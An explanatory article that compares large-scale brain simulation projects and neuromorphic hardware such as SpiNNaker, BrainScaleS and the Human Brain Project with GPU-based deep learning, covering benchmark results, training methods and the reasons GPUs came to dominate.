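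Researchers also couldn't reliably work out the unknown values by adjusting a model until its activity looked right. As Frégnac explained, different combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. Suppose a real neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel, and a model neuron receives a little of each. Both might fire five times a second, but they could respond very differently if a drug blocked half the inhibition.

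This made it hard to tell whether a simulation was right. Seung mainly complained that Blue Brain had no clear criterion of success. Researchers could test a finished simulation of a human brain by talking to it, but not a partial one. Lifelike activity is also weak evidence that a simulation is right. Blue Brain's researchers were encouraged when their model produced sparse firing and travelling waves like those in living brains, but Frégnac noted that much simpler models produce similar patterns. He also cited a review in which the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice concluded that much of the detail was probably irrelevant to some of the model's main predictions. Some of the values controlling the simulated tissue's excitability came from simpler formulas for how synapses release their signals, so a less detailed model with the same formulas might have done as well on the calcium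 test.

The project also had no account of how the simulated tissue would learn or do anything useful. Unlike a deep network in training, Blue Brain's model had no task and no error to reduce. It also had no body, and researchers compared its activity with recordings rather than with any standard of performance. A larger model would have produced more activity, but there was no reason to expect it to perform a task such as recognising a face.

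Simulating learning would have been very slow. Pipa and colleagues wrote that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of a large network in cellular detail. At five minutes per second, one day of experience would take 300 days to simulate. In that time, deep learning researchers could run an experiment, see what failed and try again many times.

### The managerial obstacles

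Management made things worse in other ways. Three people could remove a whole field from the plan, and the fight that followed took up much of the first two years. Amunts told Scientific American that the six platforms were at first "rather independent", and the project spent its last three years trying to join them. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not a member, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

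These failures help explain why the project's results were scattered, but they explain much less about why it did not simulate a brain. Blue Brain had a single leader and a consistent method, yet ten years after it started it had published a model of only 31,000 neurons. With less turmoil, the Human Brain Project would probably have produced larger and better models of brain tissue, but it would still have lacked the wiring data and a way to check the result.

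### What the project achieved

The project's most solid result is probably its atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells and combined images of the sections into three-dimensional maps of more than 200 areas. Because the maps draw on several brains, they show how much each area varies from person to person. The researchers also identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex.

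The work on epilepsy came closest to medical use. When drugs fail to control seizures, surgeons can remove the tissue where they start, but that tissue is often hard to locate. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and colleagues built models of individual patients' brains from their scans. Each model represents every brain region with a few equations for the average activity of a large population of neurons, and connects the regions according to the patient's scan. The researchers use simulated seizures to estimate where the real ones begin. A trial with 356 patients began in France in 2019, and its results were still pending when Pipa and colleagues finished their review in July 2024. These models are far less detailed than Blue Brain's, but researchers use them to answer a specific question, and the outcome of surgery gives some indication of whether the answer was right.

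EBRAINS, the online platform that grew out of the Human Brain Project, offers the atlases, data and simulation software to outside researchers. The project's own final account, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, reports 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions by September 2023. It also lists more than 3,000 publications and a spin-off company developing implants to restore some sight to blind people.

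Pipa and colleagues judged all this very favourably, crediting the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields and with creating a new research community. They were less positive about the work closest to the original computing promises. They found the research on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with little direct effect on the applications the founders had foreseen, and saw no successful overall strategy for the robotics. But they praised the neuromorphic work, mainly for turning two existing machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers could use.

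Verdicts on the project depend partly on the standard applied. The panel mostly judged it against its later aim of building research infrastructure, and the targets it beat were mainly for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. Frégnac compared the results with the original ambition. He argued in 2021 that the goal had moved from building a digital brain to building databases, and told Scientific American in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Both judgements seem fair, since the project produced tools that thousands of researchers use but did not achieve the brain simulation that it had become famous for proposing.

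### Brain simulation in 2025 and 2026

Simulations have grown much larger since Blue Brain's 2015 model. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons have branches and ion channels, as Blue Brain's do, and it has nearly 300 times as many of them. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time, and a human brain has roughly 10,000 times as many neurons as the model.

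Simulations with point neurons can be much larger. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described the Digital Brain, a model that simulated up to 86 billion point neurons on 14,012 GPUs. That matches the number of neurons in a human brain, but the model had only about 560 synapses per neuron. The researchers used brain scans to guide the connections between regions, because nobody has mapped the connections between individual neurons in a human brain. The model reproduced some features of a resting person's brain scans and responded to images in a simple visual test.

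Whole brain emulation means simulating an entire brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The closest anyone has come is a model of the fruit fly's brain. Biologists have mapped the connections of a whole adult fly brain, and in 2024 researchers used the map to build a network of more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The network correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Separate software turned the model's output into leg movements, so the demonstration did not show that the wiring alone produces the behaviour.

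Researchers use these simulations to test ideas about brains. None of them does the practical work that deep networks do, such as translating text or writing software. The fly model succeeded with very simple neurons and a measured wiring diagram, which supports Seung's view that the missing connections mattered more than the detail of each cell.

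## Did SpiNNaker simulate neurons better than a GPU?

Point neurons need little arithmetic, so a computer simulating a network of them spends most of its time moving spikes and fetching synapses from memory. Furber's group designed SpiNNaker to do this work quickly and with little power. In 2018, on a test that many groups have since run, a single GPU was faster than SpiNNaker and used less energy. SpiNNaker was faster in 2019, though it used somewhat more energy than the best GPUs, and GPUs were faster again in 2021.

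### How SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS work

A SpiNNaker chip has 18 small ARM processors, or cores, that run at 200 megahertz. Each core has 96 kilobytes of its own memory, and the cores on a chip share another 128 megabytes. A board holds 48 chips. The full machine, which the Human Brain Project helped fund, has 1,200 boards and 1,036,800 cores. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) puts the machine's capacity at roughly a billion neurons.

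The network between the cores is the most brain-like part of the design. A spike is a tiny message that has to reach thousands of places, and ordinary computer networks handle such traffic badly. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes how SpiNNaker does it. When a neuron fires, its core sends out a 32-bit packet containing only the neuron's identity. Each chip has a router that looks up the identity in a table and copies the packet to neighbouring chips, to cores on its own chip, or to both. A core that receives the packet fetches the list of the firing neuron's synapses from shared memory. It then adds each synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input, timed to take effect after the right delay.

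SpiNNaker normally runs in biological real time. Each core updates its neurons once a millisecond without waiting for the others. This suits robots, whose cameras and motors also work in real time. But if a core has too much to do in one step, spikes get lost, and the user has to slow the whole simulation down. The designers planned for 1 ms steps and about 1,000 synapses per neuron.

BrainScaleS, the Heidelberg machine, imitates each neuron with an analogue circuit whose own voltage rises, leaks away and resets, so it doesn't need to calculate the voltage. These circuits are much faster than cells, so the network runs 10,000 times faster than biology and simulates a day in about nine seconds. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the competing teams, reports that one silicon wafer holds 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. But using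 circuits makes the machine less flexible, because they determine which kinds of neuron it can imitate and how many synapses each can have.

### The shared test

The test is the network of about 77,000 neurons that van Albada and colleagues ran. The neuroscientists Potjans and Diesmann published it in 2014. It represents four layers of the cortex under one square millimetre of its surface. A smaller network can't have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. Larger pieces of cortex are more sparsely connected, so this network is a demanding test for its size.

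Some of the model's synaptic currents fade within half a millisecond, so the simulation has to advance in steps of 0.1 ms. Different machines don't produce identical spikes, so researchers count a result only if it matches a reference simulation in how often neurons fire, how irregularly they fire and how closely pairs of them fire together.

They then report the real-time factor and the energy used per synaptic event. The real-time factor is the time the computer takes divided by the biological time it simulates, so 1 is real time and 20 is twenty times slower. Ten seconds of activity in this network includes about 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

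### The GPU's win in 2018

When van Albada and colleagues ran the network on six SpiNNaker boards, they had to run it 20 times slower than real time. Simulating 10 seconds of activity took 200 seconds at 277 watts, or 5.9 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per synaptic event. They also ran the network on a cluster of ordinary processors (CPUs), using a program called NEST. At its fastest, the cluster was about 3 times slower than real time. At its most efficient, it was 4.6 times slower and used 5.8 microjoules per event, including the energy used by the network switch. SpiNNaker was therefore at least four times slower than the cluster and saved no energy.

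Seven months later, Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*, ran the network on single GPUs. Nvidia's V100 took 22 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of network activity, and even a cheap gaming GPU was faster than SpiNNaker. They did not have a V100 in their laboratory, so they estimated the V100's energy use, 0.47 microjoules per event, from that of another machine.

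Their abstract says that GPUs used up to 14 times less energy than SpiNNaker or the cluster, but that figure covers several GPUs. By the numbers in the paper, the V100 used about 13 times less energy per event than SpiNNaker. The Jetson TX2, a small GPU system for robots and other devices, used about 20 times less, at 0.30 microjoules per event. But it ran about 25 times slower than real time, according to a later comparison by Rhodes and colleagues.

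Few neurons fire in any one step, so a GPU won't necessarily do well at this. In a group of 10,000 neurons that each fire ten times a second, about ten fire in a 0.1 ms step. A program that gave each spike its own thread would leave most of the GPU idle. Knight and Nowotny's program divides the work by synapse instead. If each spike reaches 1,000 neurons in the next group, the GPU can work on about 1,000 deliveries at once.

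### SpiNNaker reaches real time

In 2019, Rhodes and colleagues ran the simulation in real time on the same SpiNNaker chips, using new software. In the 2018 version, each core updated 80 neurons and handled every spike sent to them. Giving each core fewer neurons barely reduced the number of spikes it received. The new version split the work among several cores. One updated 64 neurons, one received their inhibitory spikes, and two shared their excitatory spikes. In some runs, another core generated random input to represent signals from the rest of the brain. The cores passed their totals to one another through the chip's shared memory, which greatly reduced network traffic.

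The result was 20 times faster than the year before and used about a tenth of the energy, 0.60 to 0.63 microjoules per event. SpiNNaker was now about twice as fast as the V100 but used roughly a third more energy. To stay on schedule, it dropped any spikes a core had not processed by the end of a step, which lost between 0.8% and 3% of synaptic events. The firing statistics still matched the reference.

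This was a large improvement, but much smaller than SpiNNaker's developers had hoped for. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues expected better software to fit the network onto about 320 cores, running in real time at 0.03 microjoules per event. The 2019 version needed at least 4,840 cores and 20 times as much energy per event. About three-quarters of the power went to just keeping the boards switched on, so fitting more neurons on each chip would save a lot of energy. However, SpiNNaker's best published result on this test is still from 2019.

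### The records since 2019

GPUs first simulated the network faster than real time in 2021, and Kurth and colleagues did the same with CPUs that year (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, 2021). The biggest jumps in speed then came from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues used an IBM machine made of FPGAs (*Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, 2022). Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues ran the network 20 times faster than real time on a cluster of 35 FPGAs (*neuroAIx-Framework*, 2023), and Lindqvist and Podobas fitted it onto a single FPGA (*Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, 2024).

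Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues hold the current record, from October 2026. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, they ran the network 22.7 times faster than real time on four IPUs, Graphcore's machine-learning chips.

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Microjoules per synaptic event | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 | van Albada and colleagues |
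| 2018 | CPU cluster, most efficient setting | 4.6 | 5.8 | van Albada and colleagues |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 2.2 | 0.47 (estimate) | Knight and Nowotny |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60–0.63 | Rhodes and colleagues |
| 2021 | One Titan RTX GPU | 0.7 | not given | Senk and colleagues |
| 2021 | Two CPU nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 | Senk and colleagues |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 0.28 | Senk and colleagues |
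| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 | Senk and colleagues |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 | Senk and colleagues |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 0.79 | 0.021 | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 | Schöfmann and colleagues |

Small differences in the energy column mean little, because the measurements were made in different ways. Some teams measured the whole machine at the wall socket, while Schöfmann and colleagues counted only the power of the IPUs. Some runs also replaced the random background spikes with a steady current, which takes less computing. Later summaries don't always agree with the original papers either; for example, Senk and colleagues list SpiNNaker's 2018 energy as 4.4 microjoules instead of 5.9.

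BrainScaleS is missing from the table because the full network doesn't fit on it. A version with fewer neurons and synapses ran at the machine's usual speed, 10,000 times faster than real time, and used at most 0.012 microjoules per event. Real cortex is far more efficient than any of these machines. Van Albada and colleagues estimated that it uses 0.02 to 0.8 millionths of a microjoule per event, so even the IPUs use at least 17,000 times as much.

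### Why special hardware lost its expected lead

SpiNNaker's designers had planned for a different kind of network. A core has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, and van Albada and colleagues assumed that a network of the planned kind would use 20,000 to update neurons and 180,000 to process synapses. Cutting the time step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms makes the neuron updates ten times as frequent, so they take 200,000 cycles. By their count, the cortical network also has closer to 10,000 synapses per neuron than 1,000, so the synapses take 1.8 million cycles. The total is 2 million cycles, ten times what the core has, and other overheads doubled the slowdown to a factor of 20. In earlier tests on networks that suited it, SpiNNaker had used as little as 0.02 microjoules per event, about 300 times less than on this one.

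Other neuromorphic chips suited the network even less. TrueNorth uses far less energy per event, but it allows only 256 inputs per neuron, which was far too few. The chips with the lowest energy figures achieved them partly through design limits that excluded networks like this one. Knight and Nowotny judged that, of the neuromorphic chips they considered, only SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi could support as many connections as the network needed.

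SpiNNaker was also slow to set up. Knight and Nowotny report that preparing the network and loading it onto the machine took about ten hours, for a run of 200 seconds. A separate computer had to generate the synapses and send them to SpiNNaker, whereas the GPU program generated most of this data on the GPU itself. By Knight and Nowotny's comparisons, even the small Jetson would have needed only about five seconds for set-up. Researchers developing a model change it and rerun it many times, so the ten hours could matter more to them than anything in the table, which leaves out set-up time. SpiNNaker's developers later moved this work onto its own cores, which made loading several orders of magnitude faster, according to Senk and colleagues.

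The slow loading and the 20-fold gain in 2019 both show how much SpiNNaker depended on software its own developers had to write. *Building on models*, an article on the benchmark's influence, explains that custom hardware lacks the established software layers that come with CPUs and GPUs, so its developers have to work out everything themselves, from how a user describes a network to which core handles each neuron.

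SpiNNaker's chips were also old. Manufacturers label each generation of chip technology with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. SpiNNaker used a 130-nanometre process and the V100 a 12-nanometre one. If the number of transistors grows with the square of the reduction, the V100's process fits more than 100 times as many. Senk and colleagues found that the speed of CPUs and GPUs on this test improved at about that rate. They concluded that SpiNNaker's design was better than a GPU's, allowing for the age of its chips.

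That is a reasonable defence of the design, although several people who wrote the review worked on SpiNNaker. It also assumes that SpiNNaker would have improved with newer processes as fast as CPUs and GPUs, which nobody had tested. Researchers had to choose between the machines that existed. Between 2018 and 2023, new chips and better programs made the best GPU simulation eight times faster and cut its energy use to about a sixth. SpiNNaker2, the 22-nanometre successor, was designed to be about ten times more efficient than the original.

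The FPGA results are better evidence that special-purpose designs can beat GPUs. The neuroAIx cluster was about five times faster than the RTX 4090, even though it used 28-nanometre chips and the RTX 4090 is a 5-nanometre chip. This is partly because a GPU has a fixed delay each time it starts a new piece of work. The program that holds the GPU record starts four pieces of work per step, each with a delay of about 2.5 microseconds, so it can't run this network much more than ten times faster than real time, however fast the GPU calculates.

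The IPUs avoid a different bottleneck, fetching synapses from a separate memory chip, because each of their 5,888 cores has its own memory and together these memories hold the whole network. The IPU was designed for machine learning, but it uses the arrangement that Mead recommended in 1990. Communication between chips is still a problem, since using eight IPUs instead of four reduced the simulation speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time.

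Rhodes and colleagues argued in 2019 that SpiNNaker would have the advantage on larger networks, because it already ran across many boards and could grow by adding more, while the GPU results were for a network that fitted on one GPU. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes how programmers have since spread spiking networks over many GPUs. But speed is still a problem. Senk and colleagues discuss a model of a monkey's visual cortex that joins 32 areas, each based on the same square-millimetre network. Three programs can run it, all on CPUs or GPUs, and none comes close to real time.

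### Simulating cortex is not doing AI

The benchmark measures how useful these machines are for studying the brain. Neuroscientists want faster simulations because learning and development take hours or days. Simulating a day of brain activity takes a day on SpiNNaker and about an hour on the four IPUs. Many researchers would like to run simulations 100 times faster than real time.

This comparison provides almost no evidence about which machine is better for AI, because the simulated network has no task. It receives background input, its synapses don't change, and it produces no answer that could be right or wrong. Senk and colleagues note that the network's firing statistics stay the same even if every synapse of a given type gets the same average weight. Doing that to a trained deep network would erase most of what it had learned.

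Deep learning and neuron simulation also require different work from the chip. Deep learning consists mostly of large, regular multiplications, which GPUs do very well. Delivering spikes means fetching small pieces of data scattered across memory, which GPUs do less well. GPUs still matched or beat SpiNNaker at simulating neurons, though only SpiNNaker was designed for it, but deep learning's success didn't depend on that result.

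SpiNNaker had a real advantage in robotics, where a simulated network would have to do something useful. It finished every 0.1 ms step on time, while a GPU keeps up with real time only on average. Knight and Nowotny replied that many robot controllers average spikes over tens of milliseconds, so an occasional late step does little harm. They also pointed out that the SpiNNaker board on one existing robot was about ten times the size of a Jetson, a GPU board small enough for a flying robot to carry.

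## Why did deep learning on GPUs improve so fast?

GPUs can simulate spiking neurons quickly, but only with careful programming. Deep networks suit GPUs far better, because training one consists almost entirely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers.

### Training as matrix multiplication

Consider a layer with three inputs and two units, and a batch of four examples. The weights form a matrix $W$ with two rows and three columns, one row for each unit. The examples form a matrix $X$ with three rows and four columns, one column for each example. Multiplying them gives every unit's total on every example:

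$$Y = WX$$

$Y$ contains eight numbers. Each takes three multiplications and three additions (counting the addition of the first product to zero), so the layer takes 48 operations. The program then applies the nonlinear function $f$ to each total, which takes little computation.

Backpropagation adds two more multiplications of the same size. Let $D$ be a matrix with one entry for each unit and example, showing how much the network's final error would change if that unit's total changed slightly. The program computes

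$$G = D X^{T}, \qquad E = W^{T} D$$

where $T$ means swapping rows and columns. $G$ shows how the error over the whole batch depends on each weight, and $E$ carries the error back to the layer below. These two products take 96 operations, which brings the total to 144.

Training takes six operations per weight per example for a matrix of any size, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so a batch of 100 examples takes 600 million operations. Chips also compute convolutional layers as matrix products, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*.

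A GPU does this well because the entries of $Y$ don't depend on one another and all need the same steps. The GTX 280, a gaming card, had 240 cores and could keep thousands of small tasks in progress, according to Raina, Madhavan and Ng in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Its designers made room for so many cores by using fewer transistors for caches and control circuits, which an ordinary processor needs to run less predictable programs.

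Matrix multiplication also lets the chip reuse the numbers it fetches from memory. The 1,000-by-1,000 layer uses each of its million weights once per example, so with a batch of 100 the chip can fetch a weight once and use it 100 times. By a formula in NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance*, which also counts the inputs and outputs, the batch allows about 83 multiplications for every number moved, compared with about one for a single example. The numbers are also stored in order, so neighbouring cores can read neighbouring memory locations in a single operation.

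Moving data onto the GPU was slow. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the weights on the GPU and sent training examples to it in large chunks.

### The experiments of 2009 to 2013

Raina and colleagues at Stanford compared the GTX 280 with a two-core CPU by training deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. This training uses the same kind of matrix products as backpropagation, though the method is different. The comparison was fairly strict because the CPU ran a highly optimised matrix library. The GPU was 13 times faster on the smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million weights. It processed a million image patches in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

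The gap widened largely because the CPU slowed down on larger networks. Between the smallest and largest networks, the GPU's speed per weight rose by a factor of 1.7, while the CPU's fell by a factor of 3.3. The GPU's advantage shrank to about tenfold when each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, because this split the work into many small matrices. Raina and colleagues showed that GPUs made it practical to train networks more than ten times larger than those in recent papers, but they measured only speed, not whether larger networks would be more accurate.

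A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA provided evidence on accuracy in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained plain layered networks by backpropagation on the same model of card, using MNIST, a public set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Before each pass through the training images, their program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted them, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. The GPU ran the network and backpropagation 40 times faster than a CPU.

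| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rate was 0.39%, so the new record meant only four fewer mistakes in 10,000. It mattered more that such a simple method could match specialised ones. Many researchers thought plain backpropagation failed in deep networks because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that the networks only needed more training. Their best run took almost five days on a GPU and would have taken about six months on a CPU, so few people had tried training for that long. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". However, the nine-layer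 network did worse than the five-layer one, so adding layers was not enough.

Digits were an easy test by then. The 2012 ImageNet contest used 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted an error when the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the winning entry, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network had 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 gaming card, so they split it between two. They trained it for about 90 passes through the photographs, which took five to six days.

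AlexNet's error of 15.3% came from averaging seven networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%, 8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The runner-up combined several classifiers that relied on image features designed by people. This gap is much stronger evidence than a difference of four digits in 10,000. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used recent improvements in method, so GPUs were not the only cause. One improvement was to switch off half the units in some layers at random during training, which kept the network from memorising the photographs.

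Google tried to reach a large scale with ordinary processors. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. One of the network's units became a fairly good face detector, classifying 81.7% of test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats' faces and human bodies.

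Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, matched this with three machines holding four GPUs each. Their network had 1.8 billion weights and trained in a couple of days, and its best face detector scored 88.2% on a similar test. Their first program reached less than a third of the GPU's top speed, because each unit took input from only a small window of the image, which left most of the weight matrix as zeros. They then made blocks of units share the same window, which turned each layer into a series of small, dense matrix products, and the program ran more than twice as fast. This was a small example of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker later called the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit the available machines.

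Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11.2 billion weights on 16 machines in about three days, but it was worse than the smaller network at detecting faces, bodies and cats. GPUs had made very large networks practical to train before anyone knew how to get better results from them, at least when learning from unlabelled images.

### Why progress sped up

Deep learning had four advantages that reinforced one another. One was backpropagation, which works on networks of any size. It calculates the correction for every weight with about twice the computation needed to run the network forwards. Without it, a programmer could change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell, but a network with 12 million weights would need 12 million runs for a single round of corrections.

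Public benchmarks let researchers see whether a change had helped. Cireşan and colleagues could compare their networks with a decade of published results on MNIST without rebuilding any of the rival systems. ImageNet allowed the same kind of comparison for photographs, and AlexNet's lead of 11 percentage points was easy for outsiders to understand.

The chips were cheap because manufacturers made them in large numbers for video game players. Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything else had to write the calculation as graphics operations, according to Cireşan and colleagues. Researchers had run neural networks on GPUs this way in 2005, with modest gains. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language similar to C. The GPU speed-ups of 2009 and 2010 both came from programs written in CUDA for a card that anyone could buy. Researchers could also reuse one another's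 code. Coates and colleagues, for example, based their fastest routines on an existing matrix library.

Finally, results improved predictably with more computing and data, although researchers established this only later. For language models, the total cost of training is about

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives this formula, which is the layer count from above applied to the whole network. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

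In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error at predicting the next token falls smoothly as training computation $C$ grows, roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%. This is a small gain for the money, but the trend held over many orders of magnitude. A company could therefore estimate a larger model's error before paying to train it. In 2022 DeepMind refined the rule by showing that many models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Its 70-billion-weight model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a much larger one trained on 300 billion.

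Such curves predict a model's average error, but not which new abilities it will have. They also came eight years after AlexNet, whose builders had only a few comparisons to go on. Coates's larger network shows that scaling up could still give disappointing results in 2013. But each success made the next one easier. A good benchmark result drew in more researchers, who wrote more software for GPUs, which made larger experiments cheaper. Chip makers soon joined in. Bryan Catanzaro, an engineer at Nvidia, helped build the Stanford system in 2013.

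### Why spiking networks were hard to train

Spiking networks lacked a general training algorithm for most of this period. Backpropagation works out the effect of a weight by multiplying several smaller effects together. For a spiking neuron these are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial S}\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial U}\cdot\frac{\partial U}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the weight, $U$ the neuron's voltage, $S$ its output (1 for a spike and 0 for none) and $L$ the error. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the voltage is 0.8. Raising the weight a little might lift the voltage to 0.81, but the neuron still does not fire, so the output and the error stay the same. The middle term is zero, and so is the whole product. At exactly the threshold the output jumps, and the middle term has no usable value there either. Backpropagation therefore gives no clue about which way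 to change the weight.

A surrogate gradient solves this by replacing the middle term. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain that the neuron still sends ordinary spikes when the network runs. Only the backward calculation changes, and it uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the jump. One common type of curve has the slope

$$\frac{1}{(1+10\,|U-1|)^2}$$

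for a threshold of 1, where the 10 sets how steep the curve is. At a voltage of 0.8 this slope is 0.11, and at 0.2 it is 0.012. A neuron that nearly fired therefore passes back nine times as much of the error as one that was far from firing. The numbers are not the true effect of changing the weight, but they usually point in a useful direction, and many different curves work.

The method still has drawbacks. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a weight gets no correction if the neuron feeding it never fires. Backpropagation has to cover every time step, so a simulation of 100 steps normally has to store 100 states for every neuron. Neftci and colleagues note that GPU memory limited the size of spiking networks for recognising gestures. The steps also have to run one after another, because each voltage depends on the one before. According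 to *SpikePack* (2025), this leaves parallel hardware underused.

Surrogate gradients for spiking neurons arrived late, and Sander Bohte published one of the first in 2011. An earlier method, SpikeProp, adjusted the timing of spikes but required every hidden neuron to fire exactly once per example. IBM's convolutional networks for TrueNorth used surrogate gradients in 2016, and several groups applied them in 2018 to networks whose neurons keep a voltage over time. One of these networks performed about as well as a standard deep network for sequences. In 2019 Neftci and colleagues still described training spiking networks with hidden layers as a major obstacle. A theoretical account of why surrogate gradients work followed in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024).

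DARPA had therefore launched SyNAPSE, and IBM had designed TrueNorth, before there was a widely used way to train deep spiking networks. Their engineers could build a million neurons but didn't know how to set the connections for most tasks. The delay was only partly technical, since researchers had already developed similar tricks for networks with ordinary on-off units. If as many people had worked on spiking networks as on deep learning, someone might have made the method practical sooner.

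### Why sparse spikes do not speed up a GPU

Most neurons in a spiking network are silent at any moment, so skipping them should save a lot of work. If only 10% fire in each step, a program that skipped the rest could in principle run ten times faster. *Collapse or Preserve* (Qin, 2026) tested five ways of doing this for a convolutional layer on an Apple GPU. None gained any speed from skipping silent neurons. Two were somewhat faster than the ordinary method for unrelated reasons, and a hand-written program was about 100 times slower.

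A GPU applies each instruction to a group of values at once, typically 32, so it can skip a group of neurons only if all 32 are silent. If 10% of neurons fire at random, the chance that a whole group is silent is 0.9³², or about 3%. Skipping those groups would make the program less than 4% faster, even if checking for them took no time.

Qin's fastest method no longer tried to save work by skipping silent neurons. It merged several time steps into one and ran an ordinary dense convolution, which was up to 13.8 times faster on MNIST and slightly more accurate. The time steps in that test were only repeated random samples of a still image, so merging them removed noise. On recordings of moving hands, where timing matters, merging pairs of steps lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.3%. The GPU was therefore most efficient when the method removed much of what distinguishes a spiking network from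 an ordinary one.

Qin tested one layer on one chip with random spikes, and real spikes may cluster in ways that a program could use. Sparse connections can also help. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) reports that training on a GPU was up to 8 times faster in networks with 5% of the possible connections, and up to 15 times faster with 1%. A program can store connections compactly in advance because they rarely change, but it has to find the spikes again at every step.

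Ordinary processors also run spiking networks inefficiently. In *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), a spiking network kept the arithmetic units of a small multicore processor busy only 9.3% of the time, because the program constantly gathered weights from scattered places in memory. A modest hardware addition raised this to 52%. Researchers who trained spiking networks on general-purpose chips therefore had to compute the extra time steps without getting the expected savings.

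### The missing benchmark

Spiking networks also had no equivalent of ImageNet because no large public test that most of the field accepted was suited to their strengths. Researchers tested them on MNIST and other image datasets, but a still image contains no timing information. Spiking networks had to convert each image into a stream of spikes, then compete on a task that suited deep networks. Accuracy scores also didn't reflect any savings in power.

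Cameras that record only changes in brightness provided a better test, but the datasets were small. The hand-gesture recordings that IBM researchers used with TrueNorth in 2017 became a common benchmark. The version Qin used has 1,176 training examples, about a thousandth as many as the ImageNet contest had. Researchers could use the gesture recordings to show that a spiking network worked, but not whether it would keep improving with a thousand times more data.

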